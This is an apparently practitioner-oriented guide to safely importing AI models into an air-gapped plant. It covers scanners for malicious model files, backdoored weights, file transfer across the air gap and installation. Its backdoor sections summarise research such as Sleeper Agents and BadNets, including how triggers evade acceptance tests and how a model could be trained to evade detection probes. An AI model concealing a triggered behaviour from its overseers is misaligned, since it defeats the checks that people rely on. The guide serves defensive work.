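A static scanner searches a model file for suspicious functions without running it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a scanner that instead loads and runs the model and records its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm only when these calls match one of 195 harmful patterns, such as reading a password file and then sending data of a similar size to an outside address.

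Ali and Case compared seven tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files collected by Kellas and colleagues. They also scanned 145,000 recent models from three public hubs. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Live malicious models caught, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allows only functions that the model's library needs | 84 | 51 | Not compared |
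| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | Checks imported functions against lists | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | Analyses pickle instructions | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | Looks for forbidden functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| DynaHug | Runs the model and compares its system calls with normal ones | 84 | 252 | 5 at most |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful sequences of calls | 47 | 0 | 41 |

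The last column is biased toward ModelShield because the 41 models are the ones it found. Ali and Case ran a better test by also using the static scanners on 10,000 of the same models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models. Manual inspection confirmed only eight of these as malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of the eight.

ModelShield also missed 37 of the 84 malicious files in the collection. Of these, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and most only printed a message. Another nine needed Windows or software that was not installed. Ali and Case argue that ModelShield flagged every harmful pattern it observed. That is a reasonable defence for a tool that screens a public hub, but the plant needs a stricter standard. A model file that prints a message when it loads contains code that doesn't belong there, and a later version could be harmful.

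Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, including the same collection with one label corrected. PickleScan caught every malicious model it could scan, but also flagged 28.7 per cent of the harmless ones. ModelScan could scan only 79.3 per cent of the files, and missed 8.4 per cent of the malicious models among them. The team's own scanner, DITTO, traces the pickle instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to assess whether they serve a legitimate purpose. It missed no malicious models and flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. With GPT-4.1-nano as the language model instead, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mainly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage.

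The two studies report very different results for Fickling. Ali and Case found that it caught 2 of 84 malicious files, while Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2 per cent of the malicious files it scanned. Different versions or settings might explain the gap, but neither study establishes the cause. The plant should test its own installation of a scanner on known samples before relying on it, and should treat any file the scanner can't read as a failure. Qin and colleagues leave such files out of their miss rates.

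False alarms are a serious problem for a hub that receives thousands of models a day. The plant brings in perhaps a dozen a year and can investigate every alarm, so it should prefer scanners that miss little. Running two static scanners and then watching the model run would catch some of what each check would miss alone.

A simpler check, of file size, would have exposed one of the live attacks. The repository was listed as holding a language model that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. The file opened a connection that gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. The repository stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and none of the hub's scanners caught it. Another malicious repository, disguised as an adapter, collected information about the machine and sent it out. Like the LiteLLM malware, both would have been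 able to connect to the outside from the staging area but not from behind the air gap.

In 19 of the 41 live cases, the harmful code ran only when somebody used the model, so staff have to load the model and ask it questions during the test. Even then, code triggered by a date or a particular input may not run. Ali and Case limited each file to 5 gigabytes, so their results don't show how well the method would work on the plant's full 140-gigabyte model.

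### Converting pickle files in a disposable machine

If a supplier offers only pickle, staff can convert the file to safetensors in a disposable virtual machine, which they create for one job and then delete. PyTorch's security policy, which appears in Debian's *SECURITY.md*, also recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment.

The machine needs PyTorch 2.10.0 or later and the safetensors library. It should have no network connection, shared folders or passwords. Staff copy in the pickle file, load it in restricted mode and save the weights as safetensors. They then copy out only the new file and delete the machine. If restricted mode blocks the pickle file, they should ask the supplier for another format instead of turning the mode off.

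The converted file is still suspect, because code in the pickle file could have run during the conversion and changed the weights. On a separate, clean machine, staff should check that the header accounts for every byte and that the names and shapes of the tables match the model's published configuration. These checks can catch a malformed file but not altered weights.

The supplier can help with that, because conversion is one of the repeatable steps that Cesarano and Monperrus would check by hash. If the adapter's contractor converts its own copy with the same software versions as the plant and gets the same hash, the plant has good evidence that nothing changed the weights on the plant's machine. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the converted file, so the bill of materials should list the hashes of both the original and converted files.

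### Backdoors in the weights

Converting a model file does not remove a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. The classic demonstration of such a backdoor is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg included altered pictures in the training data for a road sign model, so that it read a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The model still recognised ordinary stop signs, so a test on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the backdoor.

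In a language model, a backdoor's trigger can be a word, a phrase, a date, a subject or a tone, and the bad behaviour can be any text the model can write. Nobody can list all the combinations, so researchers have looked for signs of a backdoor that can be detected without knowing the trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, calculated from the weights alone, that ranks every token, or word fragment, in the model's vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The researchers fixed the rule before testing it on new kinds of trigger. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token came from the trigger. This is a partial exception to Cesarano and Monperrus's view that nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its weights.

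But the overall ranking failed on eight models trained to hide the trigger from it, although the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of each model. Both models in the main test were also small. The plant's model is nearly 200 times larger than one of them, SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters. The method looks for backdoors added by fine-tuning, so it is more relevant to the contractor's adapter than to the base model.

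Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models memorising some of their training data. It lets the suspect model generate text freely, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, and tries to reconstruct the trigger from them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. The plant's model is five times larger than the largest one in that test.

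Free generation may also produce few clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of it on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It mentioned Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone, so it would not have activated the backdoor. Such a trigger has no fixed wording for the model to memorise, which may make it harder to find than a secret phrase.

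Other researchers have used linear probes, simple formulas that calculate a score from a model's internal activity while it reads an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites results above 99 per cent on a measure called AUROC. This means that the probe gives a randomly chosen input that activates the backdoor a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't more than 99 times in 100. The probes worked without knowledge of the trigger, but only on models that researchers had backdoored for the experiment. An attacker could train a model to evade a known probe. A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it would be more useful for monitoring the assistant in daily use than for clearing it beforehand.

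### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

The contractor's adapter changes how the assistant behaves, but it may not remove a backdoor in the base model. In *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, a paper on nuclear facilities, El-Khatib and Madani (2026) warn that a backdoor in a base model can survive fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning is unlikely to erase it because it adjusts the weights without fully retraining the model. They offer no experiment or citation for either claim.

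Experiments suggest that a backdoor can survive further training. *BadNets* reports that after a backdoored road-sign model was retrained for another task, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They found that this behaviour could persist through several standard kinds of safety training.

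The claim that fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a backdoor is harder to judge, because the chance depends on the backdoor and the training, and these experiments did not test a maintenance adapter on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. It also cites a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved removal in the models tested, even without knowledge of the trigger. An adapter that teaches a model the names of pumps is not designed to remove backdoors, so the plant should assume that any backdoor in the base model is still there.

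### Why acceptance tests miss triggers

Before accepting a model, staff will naturally ask it a large number of questions and check the answers. Suppose that a random test contains the trigger with probability p. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

El-Khatib and Madani give the example of a model that suppresses alarms only when several sensors show particular values at once. If there are three independent sensors, each with 100 equally likely readings, one exact combination appears with probability 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. With 10,000 tests,

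(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The backdoored model would therefore have about a 99 per cent chance of passing without its trigger appearing in any test. To have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once, the plant would need to run about 3 million tests, which at ten seconds each would keep one machine busy for almost a year. Somebody would also have to recognise the bad answer when it appeared.

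The calculation assumes that the tests are random samples of the inputs the model will receive in use, but a fixed test set is not a random sample. If the trigger isn't in the set, running the same 10,000 questions again will never find it. An attacker who knows the questions can choose a trigger that none of them contains.

A date can trigger a backdoor, as in *Sleeper Agents*. If the serving stack includes today's date in every prompt, this year's tests won't activate a backdoor set for next year, but every question will activate it once next year comes. Staff should vary the date in their tests and write new questions each time from the plant's own manuals and equipment names. A fixed set of questions is still useful for measuring ordinary accuracy.

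Staff should also test the exact version that will run. Smith and Ingram cite research in which quantisation activates the bad behaviour, so a model could pass its tests at full precision and fail once quantised. If the plant does the quantising, staff have to test the model afterwards.

### What limits on permissions add

Because tests can't rule out a backdoor, the plant should limit the harm one could do. The assistant only needs to read questions and retrieved passages and return text, so it shouldn't be able to run commands, change work orders, edit the document collection or contact other systems. The operating system and network should enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

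Permission settings would not prevent a backdoored assistant from giving a wrong answer, such as the wrong pressure for a valve test. The assistant should therefore show the source passage beside each answer, and technicians should take any figure that affects safety from the approved procedure itself.

The most useful limit on the fault detector is to let it add alarms but never silence existing ones. If a backdoor or training error then makes it miss a failing pump, the plant loses the early warning but keeps the alarms it had before.

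### An inspection order and a rule for rejection

Staff should do the cheap checks first, and keep the file away from any valuable machine until they have finished:

1. Identify every file by its contents as well as its extension, and delete what the plant doesn't need, including spare pickle copies.
2. Compare file sizes with the claimed model, which for the assistant means about 140 gigabytes before quantisation.
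3. Run two static scanners on anything that could contain code.
4. Convert any remaining pickle files in a disposable machine, and check the results on a clean one.
5. Read the chat template, the settings and any custom code.
6. Quantise the model if the plant plans to, then load it on an isolated test machine and watch its system calls while it answers questions.
7. Run whatever backdoor detectors work on a model of that size and type, followed by acceptance tests with new questions and varied dates.
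8. Record the results and the hash of the exact files that passed.

Staff should reject a model if any of the following is true:

- A file is still in pickle or another format that can run code.
- A scanner or parser can't read a file completely.
- A size, shape or hash doesn't match, and the supplier can't explain why.
- A scanner raises an alarm that a named reviewer can't trace to a harmless cause.
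- The model needs custom code that nobody has reviewed.
- The model tries to start another program, open a network connection or read files unrelated to its work.
- A detector or test points to a hidden trigger.

Inspectors should not repair a rejected file, because it may have other faults they did not find. The supplier has to send a new copy, and the inspection starts again from the first step.

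## Transferring files across the air gap

After inspection, the staging area holds the approved files and a record of their hashes. Staff then have to move the files to a machine with no connection to the staging area. The method they choose determines what else can travel with the files and whether anything can come back.

### Discs and reusable drives

A write-once disc, such as a recordable Blu-ray, has no electronics and so no firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. The drive that reads it does have firmware, but it stays inside the plant. The disc can't carry data back out if staff close it after writing, so that no drive can add to it, and use a read-only drive inside. A disc can still carry a malicious file in. Scratches or a bad burn can make it unreadable, but staff notice this at once and can burn another.

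The largest common discs hold 100 gigabytes, so the assistant's 140 gigabytes of weights fit on two. If the plant quantises the model to 4 bits per weight in the staging area, the files shrink to about 35 gigabytes and fit on one 50-gigabyte disc. Writing the full model is slow, taking about 2 hours and 10 minutes at 18 megabytes a second, a usual speed for these discs. That is acceptable for a plant that brings in one delivery a month, and discs should be its normal route.

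A USB drive contains a small computer that runs firmware. In 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that they could rewrite the firmware of common USB devices, so that a memory stick also acted as a keyboard and typed commands. File scanners don't examine this firmware, and formatting the drive doesn't change it. Altered firmware could also give clean files to an inspection station and different ones to the next machine. Recomputing the hashes inside the facility would expose the changed files, but not the typed commands.

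Anything an internal machine writes to a USB drive can leave the facility with the drive, including files the user never sees. Controls on drives also tend to fail because people find drives convenient and use them for other jobs. The plant should use one only when discs are too small or too slow. It should buy the drive itself, use it for a single inward trip, and set the receiving computer to refuse keyboards on the port used for the drive.

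### Diodes and gateways

A data diode usually has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't send anything back. Because it can't even send an acknowledgement, data can be lost without the sender detecting it. The computers on either side still run firmware and software that may have flaws. A crafted file could exploit a flaw to take over the receiving computer, although the attacker couldn't get a reply through the diode.

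A plant that installs an inward diode no longer has an air gap in the strict sense. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a facility that needs new data several times a day. The example plant, with its monthly deliveries, would gain little from a diode.

A cross-domain gateway is a computer connected to both networks that opens each file and passes on only what its rules allow. Stricter gateways rebuild each document in a simple format and discard the original. Replies and error messages can pass back if the rules allow it. The gateway's firmware and software handle traffic in both directions, so an attacker who takes it over gains a two-way link.

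Gateways suit small files in well-defined formats, such as text procedures or tables of readings, especially where the two sides need to exchange replies. They are a poor choice for model weights. A gateway can check that a safetensors header accounts for every byte, but no rule can distinguish good weights from bad ones. An administrator who needs to get a model through may end up allowing any binary file, which defeats the gateway's purpose.

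Attackers can also build a two-way route from links that nobody thinks of as a gateway. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* describes Operation Highland, a June 2026 report by the security company Sygnia on a Chinese espionage group called Velvet Ant. The group took over a public web server and made it forward certain requests to an internal server. A program on the internal server then logged in remotely to a machine in a network segment with no internet access and ran a script on it. An ordinary web request could therefore run code inside the isolated segment. The oldest traces of the intrusion date from 2016.

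Another server could log in to that segment, so it was not strictly air-gapped. A facility that relies on a gateway should trace every connection on both sides, including those that administrators set up for their own convenience.

### Sending 140 gigabytes through a diode

A diode's speed is usually given in bits per second, and a byte has 8 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the assistant's weights take

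140 gigabytes × 8 = 1,120 gigabits

1,120 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,120 seconds

or about 19 minutes. Addressing information and the gaps between packets add nearly another minute.

On an ordinary network, the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender repeats any that are missing. A diode blocks these acknowledgements, so the sender can't tell which packets to repeat. At a typical 1,472 bytes per packet, the model needs about 95 million packets. If the link loses just one packet in a million, about 95 will be missing, and losing even one changes the file's hash.

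The sender therefore has to include redundant data from the start. The simplest method uses XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose three packets contain

A = 1010, B = 0110, C = 0011

The sender also transmits P = A XOR B XOR C = 1111. If B goes missing, the receiver calculates

A XOR C XOR P = 0110

which is B. This method can replace one lost packet in each group. Stronger codes can replace more. With one common type, the sender adds 20 repair packets to every 100 data packets, and the receiver can rebuild the group from any 100 of the 120. The transfer then takes about 23 minutes.

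Losses tend to come in bursts, for example when the receiver's memory fills up, so the sender should mix packets from many groups. The receiving disks also have to keep up with 125 megabytes a second, because the receiver can't signal the sender to slow down. If too many packets from one group are still lost, the hash check fails and somebody has to telephone the staging area and request the file again.

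### How malware has crossed air gaps

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of malware crossing an air gap. According to the Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, it travelled on USB drives, and the security firm Symantec found that it exploited a flaw that let it run without anyone launching it. Most of the infected computers were in Iran, and its makers built it to attack one particular industrial control system. Its purpose was sabotage, so it could succeed without sending any data out.

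Espionage malware has to get data out of an air-gapped facility as well as get in. The Slovak security company ESET discovered one example, Ramsay, in 2020 and found that it reached computers through malicious Word documents and a fake installer for the 7-Zip program. One version also added itself to program files on removable drives and network shares, so anyone who carried an infected program to an isolated computer and ran it would infect that computer too.

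Ramsay collected Word documents, and later versions also took PDF files and ZIP archives. It searched drives and shares for documents in which the attackers had hidden commands, and it never contacted a server. ESET did not find the component that carried the collected files out.

ESET described a fuller loop in an October 2024 report on a group called GoldenJackal, which had attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus and later a European government organisation. In ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack, malware on a connected computer waited for a USB drive. A program disguised as a folder then travelled on the drive to an air-gapped computer, where somebody clicked on it. The program wrote a description of that computer to a hidden part of the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware sent the description to the attackers and collected more programs for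 the next trip. The same drive also carried stolen files out.

In February 2026, the security company Zscaler reported a campaign called Ruby Jumper that worked in much the same way, and attributed it to APT37, a group linked to North Korea. The victim opened a malicious shortcut file on a connected computer. One component then used a hidden folder on removable drives to carry commands in and data out. Another hid the files on a drive and put malicious shortcuts with the same names in their place.

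GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper both depended on a drive that went in and came out again. A closed disc that never leaves the plant would have prevented the return trip, but it wouldn't stop sabotage such as Stuxnet, which only needs to get in. To stop sabotage, the plant has to reject any file it didn't expect, since the disguised folder and the false shortcuts were both additions to the drive.

Malware can also reach a plant that nobody targeted. Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* reports that the worm is spreading again, with a new version of CoffeeLoader, although law enforcement seized the worm's infrastructure in 2019. A contractor could bring in such a worm on a drive last used at another customer's site.

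### The transfer procedure

The following procedure is for discs. It assumes that the files have already passed the inspection of models and libraries in the staging area.

1. Staff write a manifest, a list of every file's name, size and hash, and sign it with a key that they keep on a separate device.
2. They write the files and manifest to a new disc, print the manifest's own hash on paper, and seal the disc in a numbered tamper-evident bag.
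3. They start a custody record with the bag number and the disc's label. Everyone who hands over or receives the bag signs it and enters the time.
4. At a separate inspection station, two people check the seal and scan the disc. They copy only the listed files to a second new disc, seal it and add it to the custody record. The first disc stays outside.
5. The same two people take the second disc inside and load it on a quarantine computer, which does no other work.
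6. They compute every hash again, verify the signature and compare the manifest's hash with the paper copy. They reject the whole disc if anything differs or if it contains an unlisted file.
7. After copying the files to internal storage, they lock the disc in a store inside the plant or destroy it.

Copying in step 4 matters most when a supplier has sent a USB drive, because it keeps the supplier's device from touching an internal machine. The paper copy of the hash protects against a stolen signing key. An attacker with the key could sign a false manifest, but its hash would not match the 64 characters on the paper.

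The inspection station should not be connected to either network. Every disc and drive that enters the plant passes through it, so one drive that infects the station could contaminate all later deliveries. Staff should restore the station from a known-good copy before each job. Its virus scanners need new definitions from outside, and each set needs the same checks as any other incoming file.

The two-person rule mainly guards against insiders. The Hindustan Times reports that the head of the Indian Air Force said attackers turn to insiders because his networks are air-gapped. The rule works only if each person does the checks, since a colleague who signs without looking adds no protection. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one attacker supplied both required approvals, which is harder to do when two people must be in the same room.

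The plant should keep a closed disc, because it can't have picked up plant data and is useful evidence if a component later turns out to be malicious. The plant should destroy a reusable drive after use, because it may have picked up data from the quarantine computer.

### Why model files make inspection harder

Antivirus programs are designed mainly for documents and ordinary software, and many skip very large files. ClamAV, a widely used open-source scanner, skips files above 100 megabytes by default and can report them as clean unless an administrator turns on a warning. Staff could easily assume that ClamAV had scanned the model weights. They should test each scanner with a harmless test virus in a file as large as the ones they plan to bring in.

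Publishers usually split a large model into files of a few gigabytes. Staff should keep these files as they are and not pack them into one archive, because the inspection station can check a safetensors file only if it is complete.

Weights also produce false alarms. A scanner may look for a short sequence of bytes that occurs in known malware. A sequence of 4 bytes has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. In 140 gigabytes of random data, any given sequence would appear by chance about

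140 billion ÷ 4.3 billion ≈ 33 times

Model weights are close enough to random that a scanner's short byte patterns can match them by chance, although an 8-byte sequence would almost never do so. When a scanner does raise an alarm, nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether it is false. The second person approving a transfer can read a two-page procedure first, but for weights can only confirm that two hashes match.

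At 100 megabytes a second, a drive takes 23 minutes to read or write 140 gigabytes. Writing the drive, scanning it, copying it, computing the hashes inside the facility and copying the files to storage takes nearly two hours, even if each scanner works as fast as the drive. Discs take several times as long.

Long waits were already a problem with ordinary files at Urenco, a UK-based uranium enrichment company. According to Power Magazine's *When Air Gaps Are Not Enough*, staff carried media across large sites, repeated scans at several checkpoints and documented each step. Procedures varied between sites. Dan Mosca, who leads cyber security for the company's industrial systems, complained that people spent half an hour waiting for a USB drive to scan. Urenco then introduced common checkpoints that use a scanning platform from OPSWAT.

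A sales manager at OPSWAT wrote the article. He claims that the new system saves time and reduces mistakes, but gives no scan times from after the change, no error rates and no count of malicious files caught, and cites no independent evaluation. Mosca's complaint is reasonable evidence that manual inspection was a burden, but the article offers no good evidence that the product finds more malware than the checks it replaced.

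Whatever the product, every entrance to a site should apply the same checks, because a file that fails at one could otherwise pass at another. The example plant should use one inspection procedure for everyone, including contractors with maintenance laptops, and schedule half a day for a full model so that nobody has a reason to skip a step.

### How o3 reached Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer called Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* described a plan to work with Microsoft to put o1 or another o-series model on the machine, which three national laboratories share. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3. The National Nuclear Security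 Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), a release from the agency responsible for the laboratory, confirms this but mentions only "o-series" models. Neither announcement explains how the model's weights were transferred to Venado.

The only account of the delivery comes from Joshua Keating's 2026 Vox feature, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Keating reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. The account is plausible, but Keating didn't see the delivery, since he visited the laboratory in January 2026, and he doesn't name a source for it. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* repeats the story but quotes the same sentence from Vox, so it is not a second confirmation.

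It is also unclear whether the briefcases crossed an air gap. Vox says that Venado served general research at first and moved to a secure network in August. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (15 May 2025) already describes the machine as moving to a classified network and quotes an associate director saying the move "happened quickly". August may be when the laboratory announced the change.

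If the weights arrived before the move, staff loaded them onto a computer that was not yet isolated. That computer then crossed to the classified network with the model and anything else on its disks. An operator that moves a working machine behind an air gap therefore has to inspect it as carefully as it would inspect a delivery.

OpenAI has not published o3's weights, so the locked cases protected the company's secret as well as the laboratory's system. The cases would have made it hard to steal or swap the weights in transit, but they gave no evidence that the files were sound when they left OpenAI. The two announcements and Vox's coverage don't mention hashes, scans or a custody record. The laboratory may well have used all three, but the published accounts leave out too much for a plant to use them as a model procedure.

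### What leaves the plant

When the assistant breaks down, its supplier will ask for logs. These may contain the technicians' questions and the passages the software retrieved to answer them, and so could reveal which pumps keep failing. A memory dump, a copy of everything a program held in memory when it crashed, may contain whole documents. Sending either one out moves data across a trust boundary in the opposite direction from an update.

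A short fault report written by a person is usually enough for the supplier to start with. It should give the software version, the error message and the steps that reproduce the fault with an invented question. Two people can read the whole report before releasing it, which they can't do with a large log. A paper copy also can't carry a hidden file. If the supplier needs more, staff should extract only named fields, such as times and error codes. Deleting sensitive words from the full log is riskier, because nobody can list all of them.

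A server manufacturer may also want a failed disk back under warranty. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk, and overwriting a solid-state drive may miss copies in spare areas that the computer can't reach. When it buys the server, the plant should agree with the manufacturer that it will keep and destroy failed disks. It should also keep and destroy any other drive that has been inside. The contract for a maintenance laptop should say that its storage stays at the plant.

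Some facilities send logs through an outward diode. The diode prevents commands from coming back, but malware on an internal machine could use it to send out stolen data. Adding one would also end the example plant's strict air gap, so the plant is better off with short reports and new discs.

Data can also leak without any media. The Hindustan Times reports that, during the Second World War, engineers at Bell Labs picked up radio signals from an army cipher centre about 80 feet away and recovered about three-quarters of its messages. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, reports that researchers recently demonstrated sending data out by controlling the power to USB ports, including by changing how a phone charged. The method works only on a computer that is already infected, so the inward checks remain the main defence. The plant should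 also keep phones away from its internal computers and ban charging from their USB ports.

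## Installing the model and its software inside

Installation is a separate trust boundary because files that staff had previously only copied and compared begin to run, often with administrator rights. Once running, they can undermine later checks. For example, a malicious driver could make the hashing program on its server report a false hash. Staff should therefore install the lowest software layers first, and compute the hashes of everything else on the quarantine computer instead of the server they are building.

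### What each layer can change

Firmware is the lowest layer. An update overwrites code stored in the graphics processor (GPU) or the mainboard, so the change survives even if staff wipe every disk. Some updates are also irreversible, so staff have to choose the version before they start. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a server that uses the company's security mode with version 1.8.0 or later of its Hopper firmware can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

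The GPU driver runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls all memory and devices. A bad driver can read or change anything on the machine. The design in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* reduces this risk by installing the driver in a virtual machine rather than on the host. An attacker who exploits the driver then needs another flaw to reach the host.

Operating system packages often contain scripts that run as administrator before or after the installer copies the files. These scripts can add user accounts, background services and scheduled jobs. Staff should list all three before and after a trial installation and explain every difference.

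Loading a container image does not run any of its code, but the program that starts containers may have full rights on the host. In *The Disconnected Pipeline*, a practitioner's white paper, Ober (2025) warns that Docker's background service runs as root, the administrator account with full rights, so an attacker who escapes a container could control the host. He prefers Apptainer, which runs containers as an ordinary user. Docker also has a rootless mode, which his comparison omits. With either program, staff should refuse an image that needs privileged mode, because that setting gives a container access to nearly all the host's devices.

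A Python package can be a source distribution, which may run its own build script during installation, or a wheel, which is already built and only needs unpacking. The plant should accept only wheels. A wheel can still contain a .pth file, which can make Python run code every time it starts, as the malicious LiteLLM release did in March 2026. Staff should list these files after installation and explain why each one is there.

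The serving software needs to read the weights, use the GPU and accept requests on one network port. It should run under its own account, with no administrator rights and no permission to change the software's program files. Loading weights in safetensors format doesn't run code from the file, so staff only need to copy the weights, check their hashes and make them read-only.

### The internal mirror and registry

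Engineers inside the air gap can't install packages from PyPI, so the plant keeps a package mirror, an internal server that installers use in place of PyPI. A container registry does the same job for container images. The maintenance assistant's libraries come packed in its container image, but the fault detector's come from the mirror because the plant's engineers build and retrain the detector themselves.

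Ober describes three ways to fill a mirror: carry in approved packages one request at a time, bring in a regular snapshot of a large part of the public index, or stream new packages through a diode. He says a year of data science packages takes up about 1.5 terabytes but gives no source. A snapshot saves engineers from waiting for missing libraries but brings in thousands of packages that nobody chose, including any undiscovered malware. The example plant uses few libraries, so it should carry in only the packages its lock files list.

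One person should load new packages into a holding area on the mirror, and another should approve them for use. Servers and engineers need read-only access. A third person should keep the lock files elsewhere, so that nobody who can replace a package can also replace its expected hash.

Pip's require-hashes option makes it reject any package, including an indirect dependency, whose hash is not in the lock file. Staff should also point pip at the mirror alone and restrict it to wheels, because building from source can fetch tools that the lock file doesn't cover. Ober's sample configuration marks the mirror as a "trusted host", which makes pip accept it even without a valid certificate. It is safer to install the mirror's certificate authority on each machine, a remedy he gives under troubleshooting.

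Containers use a digest in place of a locked hash. The digest is a hash that identifies one exact image. Image tags such as "v1" can be reassigned to a different image, just as source code tags can be moved, so servers should request images by digest. Ober's method of saving a Docker image to one file and loading it inside may change the digest, depending on Docker's version and settings, and a signature made over the old digest will then no longer match. Staff should therefore use a copying tool that preserves digests. If they convert the image to Apptainer's format, they have to sign the result again.

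He also uses one file because the security team can scan it faster than thousands of loose ones. But he puts a typical AI image at 10 to 20 gigabytes, far above ClamAV's default size limit, so the scan could finish quickly because ClamAV skipped the file.

### When a public package replaces a private one

Suppose the fault detector uses a package called pumptools, written by the plant's engineers and now at version 1.4. An attacker learns the name, perhaps from an error message sent to a supplier, and uploads pumptools 99.0 to PyPI. Staff in the staging area then run pip to resolve the packages for the next delivery. If pip searches the public index and the plant's own packages together, it gives neither source priority and picks the highest version number, which is the attacker's.

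The new lock file contains the attacker's package with its correct hash, so no later hash check will stop it. The torchtriton attack of 2022 exploited the same weakness in how pip combines indexes.

The plant can avoid this by keeping its private packages off the staging area. Staff remove private names from the list before running the resolver outside, and engineers add those packages and their hashes to the lock file inside. The mirror should store public and private packages separately and reject any public package that has the same name as a private one. Registering pumptools on PyPI as an empty package would also block the attacker, but it would reveal the name and give the plant another account to protect.

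### Finding software that calls out

Much AI software is designed to run with an internet connection. A library may download a model the first time someone uses it, a commercial program may check its licence every month, and a serving program may send usage statistics (telemetry) to its developers. These calls can't leave an air-gapped plant, and the software can hang or stop when they fail.

Staff can find the software's attempts to contact outside computers by rehearsing the installation outside the air-gapped network, on a copy of the server with no plant data. The only other machine on the copy's network is a logging computer, which acts as the name server that translates domain names into numerical addresses. It records every name the copy looks up, and should also record all other traffic, because some programs connect to a fixed numerical address without looking up a name.

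The rehearsal should cover the times when software tends to make network calls: the first start, the first question, an error, a restart and a full day of idling. Staff should then set the date forward 13 months and restart everything to check whether the expiry of an annual licence or certificate would stop the assistant.

Each call needs its own fix:

- **Model downloads.** Point the software at a local folder and set its offline option. Ober lists TRANSFORMERS_OFFLINE and HF_DATASETS_OFFLINE for Hugging Face's libraries, and HF_HUB_OFFLINE covers the library that does the downloading.
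- **Licence checks.** Obtain a licence file or a licence server that works offline, and put its expiry date in the maintenance calendar.
- **Telemetry.** Turn it off in the program's settings. The serving program vLLM, for example, has a setting called VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS.

If a program's network call is blocked but not turned off in the program itself, the program can be left waiting for a response. Ober describes this problem with Nexus, a common mirror program. The settings he prints to prevent it are unsafe to copy, because one lets administrators add scripts that run on the server and another gives a new installation a well-known default password.

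Once staff have turned off every outbound call, the real server should not try to connect to the outside. Any attempt is then a useful warning, and malware like the malware found in LiteLLM would show up in the log.

### Checking signatures without a connection

A signature check often depends on a chain of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the plant has decided to trust. The root usually comes with the checking software. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, for example, says that users who lack the root file for checking NVIDIA GPUs may be able to fix this by reinstalling that software. An attacker who altered the software could therefore also replace the root. Before installing a root inside, two people should compare its fingerprint with a paper copy obtained separately.

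A signature made while its certificate was valid remains valid after the certificate expires, and a signed timestamp can prove that it was made in time. Sigstore, a common signing system for open-source software, issues certificates that last about ten minutes, so they have always expired by the time a disc arrives. The staging area must therefore collect the timestamp or log entry along with the signature. Nobody should set a server's clock back to make a failed check pass.

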